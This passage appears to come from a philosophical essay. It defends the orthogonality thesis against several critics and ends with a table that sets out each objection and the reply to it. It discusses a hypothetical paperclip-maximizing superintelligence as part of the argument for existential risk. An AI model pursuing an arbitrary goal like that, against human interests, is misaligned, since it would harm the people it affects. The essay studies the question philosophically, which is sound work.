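The conservation of electric charge is an obstacle of this kind. A free neutron, which has no charge, can decay into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, because the charges of the products add up to zero. It can't decay into a proton and an antineutrino alone, whatever equipment anyone builds.

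A physical obstacle to orthogonality would have to hold for every design that physics allows, not just for evolved brains or models trained on human writing. It would have to distinguish between goals. If heat made all superintelligence impossible, the physical reading would be false for the highest levels of intelligence, but for a reason unrelated to goals, since kind superintelligences would be impossible too. The obstacle would also have to rule out a great many goals, because the thesis already allows for exceptions. The critic would then need to say whether a capable planner with one of those goals would fail at planning or change its goal, and what would cause this.

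None of these critics supplies such an obstacle. Railton's common root would come nearest if it held for every possible mind, but he doesn't claim that it does. Lincoln Cannon's capacity limits distinguish between goals and apply to every design, but they don't rule out the paperclip maximizer. The frame problem is a real limit on computation, but it hinders good and bad goals equally. A paperclip maximizer could have the ability that Müller and Cannon appeal to without using it to give up paperclips. Aaronson doesn't think the maximizer is impossible.

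| Objection | Reading it attacks | Reading it reaches | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon: a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them | Unspecified; the thesis as a premise in the argument for existential risk | None | Being able to revise a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to do it |
| Railton: moral sensitivity and general learning may depend on each other | None directly; he concerns himself with what is likely by default | None, but it may lower the likelihood of an amoral superintelligence | Evidence from human brains doesn't cover every design, and noticing suffering isn't caring about it |
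| Lincoln Cannon: minds can't have goals that exceed their capacity | The literal claim about "more or less any" pairing | All three, but only for goals too complex for the agent or goals that undermine it | Restrict the thesis to goals that the agent can hold and use, which include making paperclips |
| Aaronson: intelligence and good goals tend to go together | A "practical" version about likelihood | None; he grants that a paperclip maximizer is possible | A tendency among humans may depend on sympathies that a machine needn't share |
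| *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*: without built-in values, a mind drowns in irrelevant possibilities | The physical reading | None; it bears on what evolution and current training methods tend to produce | A single goal can teach a system what is relevant, as winning did for AlphaZero |
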